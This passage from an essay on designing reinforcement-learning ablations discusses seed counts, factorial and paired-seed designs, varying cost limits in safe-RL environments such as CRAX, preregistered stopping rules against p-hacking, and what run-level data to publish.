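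More base runs also make a single unlucky cell less harmful. With ten base seeds, the correlation between two effects measured against the same base falls from 0.5 to 0.23, which would have helped with the PPOPID gains on Point Push. The runs may already exist, since Tomilin and colleagues trained every baseline with 20 seeds for their seed study. If they measured those policies the same way as the sweep's, they could use them as its base without new training.

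It is better to begin with two values that are far apart. If return rises or falls steadily across the range, measuring the trend to a given precision takes twice as many runs with five evenly spaced values as with only the two end values. The ends alone would miss a peak between them, such as the one in CRAX, where PPOPID's return is highest at intermediate entropy coefficients. But the base configuration usually lies between the ends and already has its own runs, so it provides a check for such a peak. A finer grid makes sense once the ends differ clearly from each other or from the base.

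### Settings that may interact

Unlike a one-at-a-time sweep, a factorial design can show whether the effect of one hyperparameter depends on another, because it trains every combination of the chosen values. The smallest factorial design has two hyperparameters with two values each, which makes four combinations.

The factorial design also needs fewer runs than changing one hyperparameter at a time. With ten seeds in each of the four cells, each hyperparameter has its low value in 20 of the 40 runs and its high value in the other 20. A one-at-a-time design would need 20 seeds in each of three cells, or 60 runs, to measure both average effects as precisely. The interaction is the difference between the first hyperparameter's effects at the two values of the second. Its standard error is twice that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as an average effect takes four times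 as many runs.

Corazza and colleagues used this design to study two agents in environments where a hidden sequence of events permanently changes the dynamics. One agent has to infer the sequence, and the other knows it from the start. They trained both with and without counterfactual updates, which use each observed step to revise several entries in the agent's table of values. These are the gains in average return over the first 100,000 steps:

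| Environment | Agent that infers the sequence | Agent that knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic therapy | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Traffic signal | 14.8 | 16.2 |

In the traffic environment, the gains differ by 1.4 points. This is about 5.5 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so there is probably an interaction, but it is small compared with the gains. The 0.8-point difference in genetic therapy is within the noise. By the end of training, the two gains in traffic were almost identical, at 2.4 and 2.3.

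In CRAX, a good candidate for further runs is varying PPOPID's proportional gain and PPO's clip setting together on Point Push. The existing sweep tested the gain only at a clip of 0.3, which keeps the return low there. Training agents with gains of 1 and 30 at each of two clip settings, 0.1 and 0.3, would show whether the gain matters more once the agent has learned to push the block.

### The same seeds for every setting

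Using the same seeds for every setting costs nothing and can reduce noise. The researcher subtracts the returns seed by seed and analyses the differences. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two settings' returns across seeds, and both have the same standard deviation, the average difference has variance

$$\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

Pairing runs whose results have a correlation of 0.5 reduces noise as much as doubling the number of seeds, and a correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to using ten times as many. Pairing has no effect when the correlation is zero and makes the estimate noisier when it is negative.

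Correlations between runs that share a seed can be very high. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without the option of a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. Treating the runs as independent gave a 95% interval for the change from −0.097 to 0.018, while pairing them gave −0.052 to −0.027. Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one, whether or not the basic income is available.

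Corazza and colleagues gained much less from pairing. All their agents share one set of 50 seeds, and they calculate every difference seed by seed. Their paper also gives a separate interval for each agent, so readers can work out how wide the intervals on the differences would be without pairing. Over twelve comparisons of final returns, the paired intervals are only about 6% narrower on average, although rounding makes this a rough figure. The nearly uncorrelated pairs of runs that Bjorck and colleagues found also suggest that pairing helps little. Once two agents act differently, they see different states, and the shared seed soon stops giving them the same luck.

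With three seeds per setting, pairing runs by seed narrows the 95% interval only if the correlation between paired results is above about 0.58, because pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom. With ten seeds, the correlation only needs to be above about 0.14. Researchers should therefore share seeds across settings routinely, but shouldn't count on a narrower interval when deciding how many seeds to run. They should also choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before seeing the results, rather than report whichever interval is narrower.

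Corazza and colleagues share randomness in testing as well. They evaluate every trained policy on the same 50 episodes, so no policy gets an easier set than another.

### Varying the cost limit within one environment

A setting that makes the agent more cautious may help where the frontier between return and cost is flat and hurt where it is steep. Comparing two environments is a weak test of this explanation, because they also differ in robot, task and reward. Changing the cost limit within one environment is a stronger test, because it changes the steepness while keeping the robot, task and reward the same.

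Point Goal would suit this test. Its frontier looks nearly flat around a limit of 25, but the CRAX results suggest that return falls by roughly half a point for each unit the cost drops from 25 to 10. The setting in the earlier example, which adds 1.5 points of return and lowers the cost by 5 units, should therefore gain 1.5 points at a limit of 25 and lose about 1 point at a limit of 10. The researcher trains both values of the setting at both limits and checks whether the effect changes as predicted. The base runs at the two limits also measure the slope.

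Point Goal also has the advantage of low noise. With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, about five seeds in each of the four cells would be enough to detect this 2.5-point change 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would take about 125 seeds per cell. Tomilin and colleagues have already trained PPOLag at limits of 15, 25 and 35, so training it at a second value of one hyperparameter would complete the design.

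The limit must bind at both levels. A looser limit also leaves the penalty inactive for more of training, which could shrink a setting's effect for reasons unrelated to the frontier. A change in the effect's sign at the predicted limit is therefore more convincing than a smaller effect.

### When to stop

The worst way to choose further runs is to add seeds until a result becomes significant. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, simulated experiments with no true effect, testing after every new pair of measurements. By 25 measurements per group, more than a quarter had produced a significant result at some point. Stopping at significance also exaggerates effects, because the groups happen to be far apart at that moment.

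*Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking practices, links the increase in false positives to the number of looks at the data and the number of observations added between them. In *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, Reinagel (2023) started with eight observations per group and added four at a time until the result was significant or the sample reached 1,000, which gave false positives in 43% of experiments. When she added observations only if the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, and never went beyond 32, the rate was 6.25%. With a true effect of one standard deviation, this rule also raised the power from 46% to 58%. Adding seeds can therefore be acceptable if the researcher follows a rule she wrote down before looking at the results.

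The simplest rule is to calculate the number of seeds, run them all and test once. If that seems wasteful, Albers gives a version with two looks. For a single comparison with at most 32 seeds per setting, it works like this:

1. Run 16 seeds of each setting and test at a threshold of 0.029 instead of 0.05.
2. If the result is significant, stop.
3. Otherwise, run the other 16 seeds of each, test all 32 at 0.029, and stop whatever the result.

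The overall false-positive rate is then 5%. The researcher must treat both settings the same way, because rerunning only the one with disappointing results would bias the comparison again. If the final result is not significant, the researcher publishes the interval and calls the effect unresolved.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) provides software for taking more interim looks at the results and comparing more than two agents. The software adds runs in batches, such as five per agent, up to a fixed maximum, and adjusts the thresholds to control the overall error rate. In one example with a maximum of 30 runs, it needed five per agent to separate SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it used all 30 without separating them. Mathieu and colleagues describe the two as performing equally there, but without an equivalence margin, "not separated after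 30 runs" would be more accurate. The method compares agents in a single environment, so it doesn't test whether their ranking reverses between environments.

### What a graphics processor makes affordable

Many of these designs would have been impractical a few years ago. Safety-Gymnasium, which simulates on CPUs, reached at most about 20,000 steps per second in Tomilin and colleagues' tests. At that speed, the 128 runs to test P3O's suspected reversal, at 500 million steps each, would take about 37 days. CRAX simulates on the GPU and takes 13 minutes per run on Reacher Reach. At that rate, the 128 runs would take a little over a day, and repeating the second sweep with ten seeds in all 69 cells would take about six days.

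The saving is smaller for some methods, such as SAC, which needs 41 minutes for the same run. Faster simulation also doesn't help experiments on physical robots. But simulated tasks like those in CRAX now run fast enough that limiting each cell to three seeds is largely unnecessary.

### What to publish

Even a well-planned experiment may leave a question open, and other researchers can build on it only if they have the individual runs. Averages hide a lot. In the genetic therapy environment, an agent without memory of the hidden sequence had an average return of 32.0, but when Corazza and colleagues plotted all 50 seeds, they found a dense cluster of low returns and a broad spread of higher ones. For the second CRAX sweep, the complete data would fit in a file of 207 lines, one for each training run. An ablation should come with:

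- the return and cost of every training run in every cell, with its seed number, including runs that failed
- the cost limit, and the cost of an unconstrained agent in each environment
- the training budget, the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the number of evaluation episodes
- the equivalence margin, and when the authors chose it
- every setting and environment they tried, including those they left out of the paper
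- the reversals they predicted in advance, and which runs they used to test them
- the planned number of seeds and the stopping rule, which Albers notes that papers often describe too vaguely to check
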